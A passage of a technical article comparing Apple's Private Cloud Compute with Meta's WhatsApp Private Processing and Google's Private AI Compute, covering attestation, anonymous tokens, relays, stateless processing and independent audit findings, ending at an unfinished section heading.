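# Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a Template for Private AI Processing at Meta, Google and Other Companies

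## Apple's 2024 design and how to tell copying from common ancestry

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for running AI requests on servers designed so that no one but the user, not even Apple's staff, can read the data. Apple announced it on June 10, 2024, as the server side of Apple Intelligence, its AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. The device handles lighter tasks with its own small models and sends heavier ones to PCC. Two other companies later announced systems with similar aims. Meta's Private Processing (April 29, 2025) applies AI to WhatsApp messages without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. Google's Private AI Compute (November 11, 2025) runs Google's Gemini cloud models on personal data that Google says it cannot access. In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centers, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

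### Why the model has to read the request

End-to-end encryption gives the keys to a message only to the devices at either end, so the servers in between relay scrambled text, or ciphertext, that they cannot read or process. A language model computes on a numerical form of the words, so it cannot summarize a conversation from ciphertext alone. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) concludes that giving encrypted messages to a model in the cloud undermines the confidentiality that the encryption provided.

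Cryptographers know ways to compute on data without seeing it. Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on ciphertext, and multi-party computation splits a task among several providers so that none of them holds the whole input. Both are far too slow for AI inference. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) note that the two techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, the model must work on unencrypted data and the user must trust whoever made the hardware.

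The practical alternative is to end the encrypted connection inside a machine that its owner cannot look into. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during processing, as well as in storage and in transit. Its basic unit is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area. The machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change the data and code inside it. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual computer, with its memory encrypted so that the host cannot read it.

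Isolation does not help users who cannot tell what software is running inside. The hardware therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic digest that identifies exactly which software it has loaded, and signs it to produce an attestation. The attestation's value depends on a root of trust, the component or key that every later check assumes is trustworthy. This is usually a secret that the manufacturer has built into the chip. The attestation must also be compared with a reference, which a transparency log provides. The log is a public record of software digests to which a company can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed.

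### Apple's five requirements

Apple's June 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets out five requirements. The first, "stateless computation on personal user data", means that the servers may use a request only to answer it and must keep nothing afterwards, in logs or for debugging. Another, "enforceable guarantees", means that technology must secure the promises, so that they do not depend on company policy or on equipment outside the protected servers. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic across servers. If it decrypts that traffic, it may log thousands of users' requests while engineers troubleshoot a fault.

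"No privileged runtime access" means that the system has no back door for Apple's maintenance staff, even during a severe outage, and no way to add one later by loading extra software. "Non-targetability" means that an attacker cannot target one chosen user without attacking the whole system. Apple contrasts this with an ordinary cloud service, where every application server holds credentials for the entire database, so one breached server can expose any user's data. The last requirement, "verifiable transparency", is that outside researchers can check the other promises and confirm that the software they examined is the software running in production. Companies have long let auditors read their code, but very few have given a customer's phone a way to check that the server it contacts is running the audited code.

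### One request through PCC

Before sending a request, the phone needs an anonymous credential, a token that proves it may use the service without identifying its owner. The phone first identifies itself to an Apple identity service and receives an initial token. It then exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens at a separate service, without revealing who is asking, and uses them to make requests. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered Apple's software and confirmed that iPhones and Macs follow the protocol, with some deviations in how they handle tokens.

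Apple cannot link the two steps because it signs the tokens blind. Suppose Apple's public RSA key is (N, e) and its private exponent is d. The phone takes a token m, picks a random number r and sends m·rᵉ mod N, which reveals nothing about m. Apple raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r mod N, because (rᵉ)ᵈ = r mod N. The phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. (Working versions hash and pad m first.) When the token later comes back, Apple can verify the signature but cannot match it to a signing request.

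To send a request, the phone asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes, and gets back a small group that is likely to be available. The load balancer has no information about the user, so it cannot steer a particular person to a particular node. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, compares the attested measurements with the public log, and encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass can decrypt it. Because each request is encrypted for only a small group, a single compromised node could decrypt only a small portion of incoming requests.

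The encrypted request then goes through an Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) relay, a server run by another company. The relay operator can see the sender's internet address but not the request's content, and it forwards the encrypted request to Apple without the address. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token, and the node decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer.

Then the node deletes the data. Deletion relies on software because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a machine to delete data it has read. Apple added two safeguards against programming errors. The node periodically recycles the memory areas that have handled user data. At every reboot, its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, also creates new random keys for the data volume and does not store them, so anything written to the disk before the reboot becomes unreadable.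 The nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging system, and only metrics and logs that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them.

In the 2024 design, all this ran on servers that Apple built around its own chips, with a stripped-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple protects the entire server, whereas most confidential computing isolates one part of a machine so that nobody has to trust the rest of its software. This choice made physical tampering a central concern. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again while an observer from outside the company watches. Apple issues the server's certificate only after this check, and phones refuse to send data to any server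 without one.

### What Apple opened to inspection, and the first objections

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. So a phone may send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. But the log entry fixes the image's digest from the start, so Apple cannot later publish a cleaner version in place of the one it ran.

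On October 24, 2024, in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released a detailed security guide, source code for some key components under a limited-use license, and a Virtual Research Environment. The environment lets anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory download a PCC release, check the log's consistency, start the node software in a virtual machine, run a demonstration model on it and modify the code. Apple had given these resources to selected researchers and auditors earlier. It also extended its bug bounty to PCC, with up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions, $250,000 for obtaining a user's request data outside the protected boundary and $100,000 for getting a node to execute unattested code.

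Apple's openness is limited because, as Dittmar and colleagues observe, researchers cannot rebuild the published binaries from source, so the product could differ from its specification. The security firm Trail of Bits had raised deeper doubts in *PCC* within days of the announcement. It praised the design as excellent in conventional security terms but noted that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A user who doubts Apple itself therefore gains only limited assurance from a statement signed by Apple's hardware. The firm also expected custom chips to be hard to audit and slow to receive fixes that leading vendors had already made. Apple's M2 processors were still vulnerable at that time to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that lets one program read another's AI output from graphics memory.

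Trail of Bits also asked whether Apple would ever train models on PCC, since a trained model retains traces of its training data. Apple's first requirement, read literally, forbids such training. The objection about keys is harder to answer, and it applies to any company that designs the chips, runs the servers and signs the attestations.

### The older work

Companies may build similar systems because they copied a successful design or because they all assembled the same available parts. The second explanation is worth taking seriously here because most of the technologies in PCC were already years old in 2024, when Trail of Bits described it as a "well-thought-out combination of established technologies".

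Apple's post names two of them, Intel SGX and AWS Nitro attestation, as specialized ways of proving which software a server runs. Intel brought SGX to market in 2015. It creates enclaves, small encrypted regions of memory that can attest to their contents. In 2017 the messaging app Signal used SGX in a way close to PCC. A phone checks that an enclave runs the code Signal has published, then sends it the phone's address book to learn which contacts use Signal. In 2020 Amazon launched Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines with no persistent storage or interactive access. Those restrictions cover much of what Apple would later require on statelessness and privileged access. AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, reached the market in 2021, and both Meta and Google rely on it. Researchers also used TEEs in federated learning, where many devices train a model together. *Toward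 provably private learning from federated data* (2026) cites Intel's OpenFL of 2022 as an example, and lists the Apple, Google and Meta services side by side without describing any of them as derived from another.

Google was working on private processing before Apple announced its 2024 design. Its Project Oak, public by 2020, develops open-source software for attested and encrypted sessions with TEEs. Private Compute Core, introduced with Android 12 in 2021, isolates the processing of sensitive data on the phone, and in December 2022 Google described how outsiders could verify its software. The name of Google's Private AI Compute is about as close to Private Compute Core as it is to Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

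The parts that hide the user's identity have an equally long history. David Chaum proposed blind signatures in 1982, and the Privacy Pass protocol, whose tokens PCC's resemble, dates from 2018. Meta released its Anonymous Credential Service (ACS) as open source in December 2022. The Internet Engineering Task Force published OHTTP as a standard in January 2024, five months before Apple announced PCC. Apple had already separated users' addresses from their traffic in iCloud Private Relay, its 2021 browsing service. Dittmar and colleagues call PCC's relay arrangement very similar. PCC's transparency log follows the model of Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates that Google engineers specified in 2013.

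### Evidence of borrowing

Resemblance alone is not enough to tell whether a company copied Apple or drew on the same earlier work. Given that earlier work, both Apple's and Google's systems would be expected to use TEEs and encrypted memory, the shared features Clarke (2025) pointed to when writing of déjà vu in *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI*. Better evidence of copying would be an acknowledgement by Meta or Google, wording that repeats Apple's, a timetable that left room for influence, or design choices that the older technologies do not explain.

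Neither Meta nor Google mentions Apple in its main documents. For Meta, these are its announcement and its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which it has revised as recently as October 2026. For Google, they are its technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), and its public announcement, *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025). An engineer may have credited Apple in a talk or an interview. Both companies do name other sources. Meta reports that its virtual machines start with boot code from Google's Oak, and Google lists Private Compute Core among its foundations. But those credits mostly concern software and infrastructure that the companies use, and Apple had released its source code only for analysis, so the lack of any mention of Apple is weak evidence that they developed their designs independently.

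The wording is more telling. The table sets Apple's five headings beside the nearest ones in Meta's announcement and Google's brief.

| Aim | Apple, June 2024 | Meta, April 2025 | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | "Stateless computation on personal user data" | "Stateless processing and forward security" | "Ephemeral by design" |
| Enforce by technology | "Enforceable guarantees" | "Enforceable guarantees" | No matching heading |
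| Keep staff out | "No privileged runtime access" | "Confidential processing" | "No privileged access to user data" |
| Prevent singling out | "Non-targetability" | "Non-targetability" | "Non-targetability with IP protection" |
| Allow outside checks | "Verifiable transparency" | "Verifiable transparency" | "External verifiability" |

Three of Meta's five headings match Apple's exactly, and a fourth nearly does. Both companies define non-targetability in a sentence that begins "An attacker should not be able to" and ends with a compromise of "the entire" system. A 22-word sentence in Meta's announcement, starting "We limit the impact of small-scale attacks", is identical to one in Apple's post. Meta's current white paper also uses Apple's phrase "a small, restricted set of operational metrics" to describe the limits on remote diagnostics, and in both texts the diagnostic tools are deterministic.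 The 22-word match is too long to be a coincidence, so somebody who worked on Meta's announcement almost certainly had Apple's text at hand, unless both companies drew on a common source that neither names.

That finding concerns the writing, and an engineering team can build a system first and borrow the vocabulary later. Meta also did not adopt all of Apple's definitions. Apple says an enforceable guarantee requires that engineers be able to constrain and analyze every component it depends on, while Meta uses the term to mean that tampering must either make the system "fail closed" (stop accepting data) or be publicly discoverable.

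Google's text offers much less evidence of copying. It shares the distinctive word "non-targetability" with Apple's, and its promise that data is "not available to anyone other than the user" closely resembles Apple's "isn't accessible to anyone other than the user". But Google organizes its requirements differently. It names three overall requirements, including serving private inference at very large scale, and most of the phrases in the table come from a list of defenses against insiders.

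The dates of the outside reviews show that Meta and Google designed their systems well before announcing them. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that Trail of Bits examined Meta's system from February 3 to 28, 2025, under goals that already included non-targetability and verifiable transparency. The system was then running inside Meta's network, less than eight months after Apple's post. That is quick for a system of this kind, though Meta could buy the protected processors from AMD and NVIDIA and already had ACS. NCC Group released its *Public Report* (2025) on the day Google made its product public, but it had begun reviewing the architecture in April 2025, at about the time of Meta's announcement. Google's basic architecture therefore existed before Meta had disclosed much that Google could have copied.

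Google may also have started before Apple's announcement. Google writes that it extended its Titanium security hardware to its own AI chips, beginning with the sixth generation, Trillium, to meet the needs of Private AI Compute. It unveiled Trillium in May 2024, about four weeks before Apple presented PCC, and such chips take years to develop. If the protections were part of the original Trillium design, Google was planning private inference before Apple published its post. But Google may have added them later, in firmware or in the surrounding server, in which case Trillium's date is little evidence of an earlier start.

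The remaining test is to compare the designs themselves. Attested code that the public can inspect is not evidence of copying from Apple, since Signal offered it in 2017. Non-targetability is better evidence. Relays and blind-signed tokens existed before PCC, but Trail of Bits wrote in June 2024 that non-targetability "hasn't been applied to ML before". Within a year and a half, Meta and Google had both adopted it by name, and each used a third-party relay and anonymous tokens to implement it.

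## How a phone verifies the server at Meta and Google

In all three systems, the phone checks the server before sending a request, but the checks differ. In PCC, the phone compares the server's attestation with a public log. WhatsApp does much the same with a statement signed by an AMD chip. A phone using Private AI Compute checks only that the server can use a particular secret key, and relies on Google's internal systems to have examined the server's software.

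### From AMD's chip to WhatsApp

The third version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), dated October 20, 2026, describes the check. When a server starts a confidential virtual machine, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes a digest of the boot software: the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system checks the main one against an expected digest it contains. An attestation agent in the main file system then checks the application software. On machines that run the AI model, the virtual machine also compares the NVIDIA graphics chip's attestation with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they differ.

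These measurements must then be tied to one particular connection. WhatsApp sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The agent creates a new key pair and collects the nonce, AMD's certificates and the log's signatures in a bundle. The security processor then signs a report, which in outline is:

report = Sign(measurement, firmware versions, H(public key), H(bundle))

Here H is a cryptographic hash, and the signing key is unique to that chip and its firmware version. The hash of the public key shows that the attested machine created the key pair, so no machine between the phone and the server can decrypt the traffic. The nonce in the bundle shows that the report is new.

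WhatsApp then checks the report, and closes the connection without sending any messages if a check fails:

1. The chip's signature is valid, and AMD's certificates lead from it to the AMD root key stored in the app.
2. The nonce and the public key match those of the current connection.
3. The chip's firmware is at least as recent as the minimum version written into the app.
4. Cloudflare, the internet company that keeps Meta's transparency log, has signed the software's digests, and the signatures have not expired.
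5. None of the software is on the revocation list, which Meta publishes every three hours and which is valid for 24.

The phone makes these checks only on the first server, the orchestrator, which checks the model servers in the same way. The orchestrator applies the stricter of its own minimum firmware version and the phone's, so out-of-date settings on the server cannot weaken the check.

### What Trail of Bits found in Meta's check

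Several of these steps were missing or faulty in February 2025, when six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the system. They spent two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. The consultants had the source code and access to working servers, and ran Meta's virtual machines on host software they had modified to be hostile. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta engineer with physical access.

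They reported 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 of medium severity, 4 of low severity and 12 informational. They then spent five more engineer-days checking Meta's fixes, and classified 16 findings as resolved, 4 as partly resolved and 8 as unresolved. None of the unresolved findings was above low severity.

One high-severity finding was that the signed report originally contained nothing from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could copy its report and private key and keep using them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a fake server anywhere in the world could then have passed as genuine. Meta fixed this by adding the nonce to the report.

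Another problem concerned firmware versions. WhatsApp read the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself helps to produce, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version number. WhatsApp now checks the number against the version recorded in AMD's certificate for the signing key. This works because old firmware cannot sign with the key for newer firmware.

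The log checks had gaps too. Cloudflare keeps separate logs for different kinds of software, but WhatsApp did not check which log a digest came from, so a Meta engineer could have entered a malicious image in a lightly guarded test log and phones would have accepted it. The log signatures never expired, so Meta could have returned to an old version with a known flaw. In one test, a server started its main program even though its check of a logged file had failed. Meta fixed all three problems. When reviewers checked the fixes, WhatsApp still accepted entries from any log on a trusted list, but according to Meta's 2026 white paper, it now accepts entries only from the log meant for the server it is contacting.

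The reviewers also found ways to change what a server did without changing its measurement. The virtual machine loaded some configuration files after the chip had measured it, so a malicious file could have made it run extra code while its attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts what those files can contain. NCC Group (2025) began a separate assessment of Meta's system in late January 2025. It reported another 21 findings, according to heise online's coverage of *Writing Help*.

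### From a stored key to Google's TPUs

Google's phones perform a narrower check, according to NCC Group's review of Google's system. Google's technical brief can give the impression that the check is similar, because Google writes there that the phone and the frontend server, the first machine to handle a request, establish "mutual attestation of auditable binaries".

According to NCC Group, the phone's software contains a public key. The matching private key is in Keystore, an internal Google service that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Keystore uses the key for a frontend server only if the server presents a signed token from Borg Prime, which coordinates all the tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after verifying an attestation that the server is running the right software on genuine protected hardware. The phone and Keystore rely on this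 check and do not examine the attestation themselves.

The frontend server passes the request to another protected server, which chooses a machine with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to run the model. Each protected server creates a key pair when it starts and obtains a time-limited Borg Prime token for the public key. Servers use these tokens to identify one another. The TPU machines use protections that Google built in place of a standard TEE and calls comparable. The root of trust for these protections is Google's own Titan security chip.

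The two accounts are largely compatible, because a later passage of Google's brief describes the same arrangement as NCC Group does. Google provides a secret key to servers that pass its internal attestation, and phones communicate only with servers that can show they control that key. The accounts differ on whether the key reaches the server or stays in Keystore. In both, Google's systems evaluate the attestation, and the phone can verify only that Google has authorized the server.

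### What NCC Group examined at Google

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system in 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the architecture, 20 on the encrypted sessions and attestation between servers, and 44 on the frontend's source code, the relay that hides users' addresses, the log and the limits on outgoing data. They spent the other 15 writing the public report. The review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps that use the service, and the code of the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers.

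NCC Group made 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings were ways to interrupt the service by exhausting a program's memory, and the third concerned identifying users. One low-risk finding was that the session software did not verify a complete record of the exchange that sets up a connection, which might allow attacks on the protocol. The consultants also noted a fragile function, meant to tie an attestation to its session, that reported success when there was no successful attestation to check. They considered this unlikely to matter unless another part of the software failed, and did not count it as a finding.

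The totals of 28 problems for Meta and 11 for Google do not mean that Google's system is safer. Most of the serious problems at Meta were in the virtual machines and the handling of AMD's attestation, and NCC Group did not review Google's AMD platform. Trail of Bits also ran Meta's virtual machines and attacked them, whereas NCC Group recommended that Google have its running system tested.

### If the company itself is the attacker

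Suppose the company, perhaps under a secret court order, decides to run altered software that copies every request to another system. The table compares three ways it could do this.

| Method | Apple's 2024 design | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the software without logging it | Phone sends nothing | WhatsApp closes the connection | Phone sends the request, and there may be no public evidence |
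| Log the software, then run it | Phone sends the request, but anyone can later study the software | WhatsApp sends the request, but eligible researchers can later study the software | Phone sends the request, and only a digest is public |
| Forge the attestation | Phone sends the request, because Apple controls the keys | Requires AMD's help or a key extracted from a chip | Unnecessary, because the phone does not examine the attestation |

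The first method works at Google because Borg Prime could issue a fraudulent token to an altered frontend server, a possibility NCC Group describes. Keystore would accept the token, and the phone would receive the expected key. Google publishes the digests of its server software before using the software, but the phone's check, as NCC Group describes it, would not detect a missing digest. The relay would still make it hard to single out one person's requests.

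Meta could also get the altered software past the phone by logging it. Cloudflare receives only a digest, so it cannot judge what the software does. But the log would keep a lasting record of a version that Meta has promised to release to researchers. The researchers could find the copying code, or notice that Meta had never released the version. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while, provided that someone is likely to discover it.

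Malicious changes are harder to discover at Meta because outsiders cannot rebuild the virtual machines from source code and compare the result with the published version. Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity problem. In their example, an engineer replaces the boot program with one that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte digest. The replacement behaves normally in tests, but the engineer can now find a malicious file that passes in about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Meta has since automated its builds and tied them to recorded source code, which makes such a change easier to catch inside the company. The finding remained only partly resolved, and in April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that full reproducibility was still a challenge. Apple's published software has the same limitation.

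Each company also writes the software that performs these checks on the phone, so it could bypass them all by issuing an update that leaves them out. Researchers could discover this by taking the update apart, but they would be less likely to obtain one sent to only a few people. Hess and colleagues did not examine attacks that give different users different versions of WhatsApp.

### Is this power unavoidable?

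NCC Group concludes that Google has limited the risk to users' data well, unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides to" expose it. It argues that no practical design could remove this exception, because the model must work on unencrypted data and whoever builds the hardware can add a hidden channel that copies it. Google builds the TPUs, so it cannot give up this ability. NCC Group considers relying on Borg Prime appropriate under these conditions and says it lets Google use its existing internal security procedures.

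The first part of the argument is sound, but it does not justify relying on Borg Prime. Adding a hidden channel to a chip means redesigning, manufacturing and installing the chip, which takes a long time, involves many people and leaves physical evidence. Issuing a fraudulent token requires only a change to Google's internal software, which Google could later reverse. A government could more easily compel the software change.

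Google could also close the route that NCC Group describes. The frontend server runs on an AMD processor, so the phone could require a report signed by AMD's chip and compare it with a public log, as WhatsApp does. The frontend could check the next AMD server in the same way. Google would still control the TPU machines at the end of the chain, which is the only control that NCC Group's argument shows to be unavoidable. The existing design protects well against rogue employees, because Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs under separate procedures that no single insider can override.

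The argument also applies to Apple's 2024 design, which ran on Apple's own chips. But Apple could not simply run unlogged software; it would have had to make its hardware sign a false statement or put a rigged server into service, despite the outside observer who watches its inspections. Apple says its core requirements have not changed now that PCC also runs on Google Cloud, though the hardware there comes from other companies.

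Meta runs WhatsApp's servers but cannot sign an attestation report as AMD, so to forge one and deceive the phone it would need either a chipmaker's cooperation or a key extracted from a chip. AMD and NVIDIA could build a hidden channel into their chips, but they do not run the servers. This division means users must trust more companies. Hess and colleagues excluded both a chipmaker's backdoor and the theft of AMD's root key from their review.

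The division also depends on Meta checking the chips. At the time of the review, Meta's servers did not verify the NVIDIA chips' attestations, so a malicious device could have posed as an NVIDIA chip and recorded the data. Meta fixed this high-severity flaw.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple lets anyone with a suitable Mac download and run its server software. Meta promises to give "eligible researchers" its software, its revocation lists and the identities of its approved machines. These researchers can run the software in conditions close to production. Meta may delay a release that contains another company's undisclosed security fix, typically for up to 90 days.

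Meta logs digests of its models and system prompts but keeps the files themselves private, so the public cannot see what instructions the model receives. Meta states that the files contain no executable code, and outside firms examine them under confidentiality agreements. The digests leave out file names, so an insider could make the server treat one logged file as another. This low-severity finding was unresolved in August 2025.

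Cloudflare's log for Meta also gives weaker guarantees than a standard transparency log. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single value. If anyone changes an old entry, the value changes, so two people can compare it to confirm that they have seen the same history. Meta's log is a simple list, which Cloudflare timestamps and signs entry by entry. Cloudflare could show two researchers different versions of an old entry, and they would have to compare that entry to notice. Hess and colleagues suggested including each log digest in the next one:

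Dₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Dₙ, Tₙ₊₁)

If each new digest of the log were computed from the previous digest and the new entry, two people with the same latest digest would know that they had the same history. Meta said in 2025 that future versions would allow cryptographic verification, but its October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log without a Merkle tree.

Google offered outsiders less at launch. It published digests of its server software, and the code for its encrypted sessions was already open source. But a digest only identifies a program and doesn't show what it does. NCC Group found that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check the software, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether anyone had tampered with it. The instructions for auditors were still changing and did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve software were the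 right ones.

In November 2025 Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence, to release more code and binaries, and to extend its bug bounty to Private AI Compute. By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that it had done any of these, though it may have made some changes quietly. In September it announced server-side memory for Private AI Compute (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the assistant's memory is meant to be available across a user's devices. If Google ran altered software on a server that keeps this memory, the server could expose more than the current request, so the promised inspections matter more.

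## Keeping no data and hiding who sent it

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but privacy also depends on what that software does with a request. The three companies promise that the server keeps nothing after it replies, that staff cannot see a request while the server processes it, and that nobody can single out one user. Any of these promises can fail while the others hold. For instance, a server that deletes every request could still let an engineer watch requests arrive.

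### What remains after the reply

Apple relies on deleting requests and discarding disk keys, whereas Meta mainly relies on giving its software nowhere to store a request. According to Meta's white paper, the orchestrator has no database access and writes no requests to storage. It treats each request as new, so the phone must resend the conversation's earlier messages with each new one.

Meta also limits what the model servers keep. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word in a cache to avoid recomputing them. An AI service can save money by keeping this cache after it replies, because the next request in a conversation begins with the same text. Meta turns off this reuse, so the cached results disappear with the request. If each exchange adds 200 words, a model that keeps its cache processes 4,000 words over 20 exchanges. A model that doesn't must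 reprocess the whole conversation each time, for a total of 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 words.

Meta also reboots its virtual machines regularly, though it does not state how often. Hess and colleagues note that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware creates new memory-encryption keys at each launch, so any encrypted memory copied before a reboot should become useless. They found no sign that the system kept user data after processing, but programs inside the virtual machine write unfiltered logs to local files. Staff cannot open these files. If a bug put part of a message into a log, though, that text would presumably stay there until the next reboot.

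An eavesdropper could also keep copies of data that Meta deletes, and Hess and colleagues warned that encrypted traffic recorded now could be decrypted years later with a quantum computer. Meta had not solved this problem by August 2025, when it said it was working on stronger encryption.

Google promises to discard data when the user's session ends, whereas Apple promises to discard it after sending the reply. This made little difference at launch because, according to NCC Group, the phone negotiates a new session for each prompt. The server-side memory that Google announced in September 2026 differs more from Apple's approach. It is designed to keep information for later requests, so it cannot be stateless in Apple's sense, however well Google protects it.

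Google also blocks outgoing data by default. NCC Group briefly reviewed more than 370 internal services that the protected servers could contact and found few obvious privacy problems. Google acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore these restrictions, so they guard mainly against accidents.

Older practice explains most of these mechanisms. Engineers have long built web servers that keep no data of their own, Amazon's 2020 enclaves had no persistent storage, and AMD's chips change their memory keys anyway. Apple may have influenced how strictly Meta applied the idea, since Meta gave up a cache that would have saved it money, but any company that took the promise to keep no data literally would have had to give up the cache too.

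### What staff can see

All three companies removed remote shells, the usual way for engineers to log in to a server and run commands. Engineers still need to find out why a server is failing, so each system lets some information out.

Unlike Apple, Meta kept ordinary text logs but filters them. The team behind each service lists message patterns that contain no user data, and only messages that match leave the virtual machine. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the digest that phones check. Numerical counters are not filtered. Meta also exports figures for processor and memory use, but only for the whole virtual machine and at coarse intervals, because more detailed figures might reveal something about individual requests.

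For harder faults, Meta has a diagnostic program inside the virtual machine. It offers a fixed set of operations and limits how often staff can use some of them. Its crash reports leave out any recent program activity it cannot identify, in case that activity contains user data. Apple's design explains these restricted diagnostics better than Amazon's enclaves, which are only enough to explain the removal of the shell. Apple had already described much the same replacement for ordinary tools, in words that Meta partly repeats.

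Hess and colleagues did not review the log filter, but they found a possible leak in the WhatsApp app. When a server returned certain errors, the app could copy the response into its own logs, which Meta's engineers could search if they had permission. Meta's logging specification allowed it to keep such records for 30 or 90 days. The reviewers rated the leak low severity, and Meta left it unresolved, saying that it relied on code review and on collecting little data.

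Staff who control the host computer might also learn something about user data without opening the virtual machine. In a "prime and probe" attack, a program fills the processor's cache and then checks which entries the virtual machine has displaced. Hess and colleagues warned that this might expose user data while the server splits text into pieces for the model. AMD does not claim to prevent such attacks, and the issue was unresolved in August 2025. On Google Cloud, Apple also checks the host's software, which makes it harder for staff to run a spying program there.

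Google rules out administrative access to user data even in an emergency. It also disabled crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory made when it crashes. NCC Group watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs that handle user data, and no dumps appeared. But the tool for investigating crashes still displayed the programs' error output. Google said its systems tag any processing of user data and remove everything from the output except fixed text written by the programmers, but acknowledged that this redaction could have bugs. NCC Group could not independently verify that the output never contained private data.

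Google's staff can also see aggregate statistics, which protected servers compute with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that one person's data barely affects the result. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the noisy calculation, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Google's brief gives no value for ε. Collecting statistics from requests would break Apple's first requirement even if the statistics exposed no one. Google had already used differential privacy in other products, and its log redaction is also part of its wider infrastructure. Its controls on staff therefore come more from its own practice than from Apple's.

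### Relays and tokens

All three systems hide the sender's IP address and replace the user's account with an anonymous token to stop an attacker from targeting a specific person.

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | OHTTP, run by another company | OHTTP, run by Fastly | MASQUE, run by Cloudflare and Fastly |
| Token | Blind RSA signature | Blinded value that only Meta can check | Blind RSA signature |
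| Reuse | Each token works once | Each token works a limited number of times | The phone starts a new session for each prompt |

Fastly, like Cloudflare, runs a worldwide network of servers. MASQUE carries a whole connection through a relay, while OHTTP passes on separately encrypted messages.

Meta's tokens use elliptic curves, on which points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Meta has a secret number k and publishes Y = kG, where G is a fixed point. The phone picks a random value x, converts it into a point H(x), and hides that point by adding rG, where r is another random number. Meta multiplies the result by k and returns

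k(H(x) + rG) = kH(x) + rY

The phone knows r and Y, so it subtracts rY to get kH(x). Later it sends Meta x, along with a hash computed from x and kH(x). Meta can recompute the hash, but it cannot tell when it issued the token because it did not see x at the time. Reusing a token weakens this anonymity a little, since Meta can tell that requests with the same token came from the same phone.

Meta and Google share Apple's aim of choosing a server without knowing whose request it will handle. Trail of Bits described that aim in 2024 as new to machine learning, so Apple's design is a better explanation for it than older practice. Neither company simply copied Apple's parts, since Meta took its tokens from the service it had released in 2022 and Google chose a different relay protocol from Apple's.

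### How Meta could have marked one user

Blinding works only if everyone receives the same keys. In February 2025, WhatsApp fetched the public token key from Meta about every two days and the OHTTP key every day. Hess and colleagues found that Meta could have given one person a unique key, recognized later requests that used it, and sent them to a compromised server. Meta could also have issued that person a faulty token and waited for a request whose token failed. The reviewers rated all three problems as medium severity.

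Meta fixed them. Phones now get both keys from Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones, and they check Meta's signature on the keys. With each token, Meta must also prove, without revealing k, that it used the same k as in its public key. WhatsApp rejects the token if the proof fails.

These fixes, like the relay itself, depend on Fastly not cooperating with Meta. Google's users similarly depend on its relay operators not cooperating with Google. NCC Group considered a court order the most likely way that Google and an operator would jointly identify users.

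### Matching people by place and time

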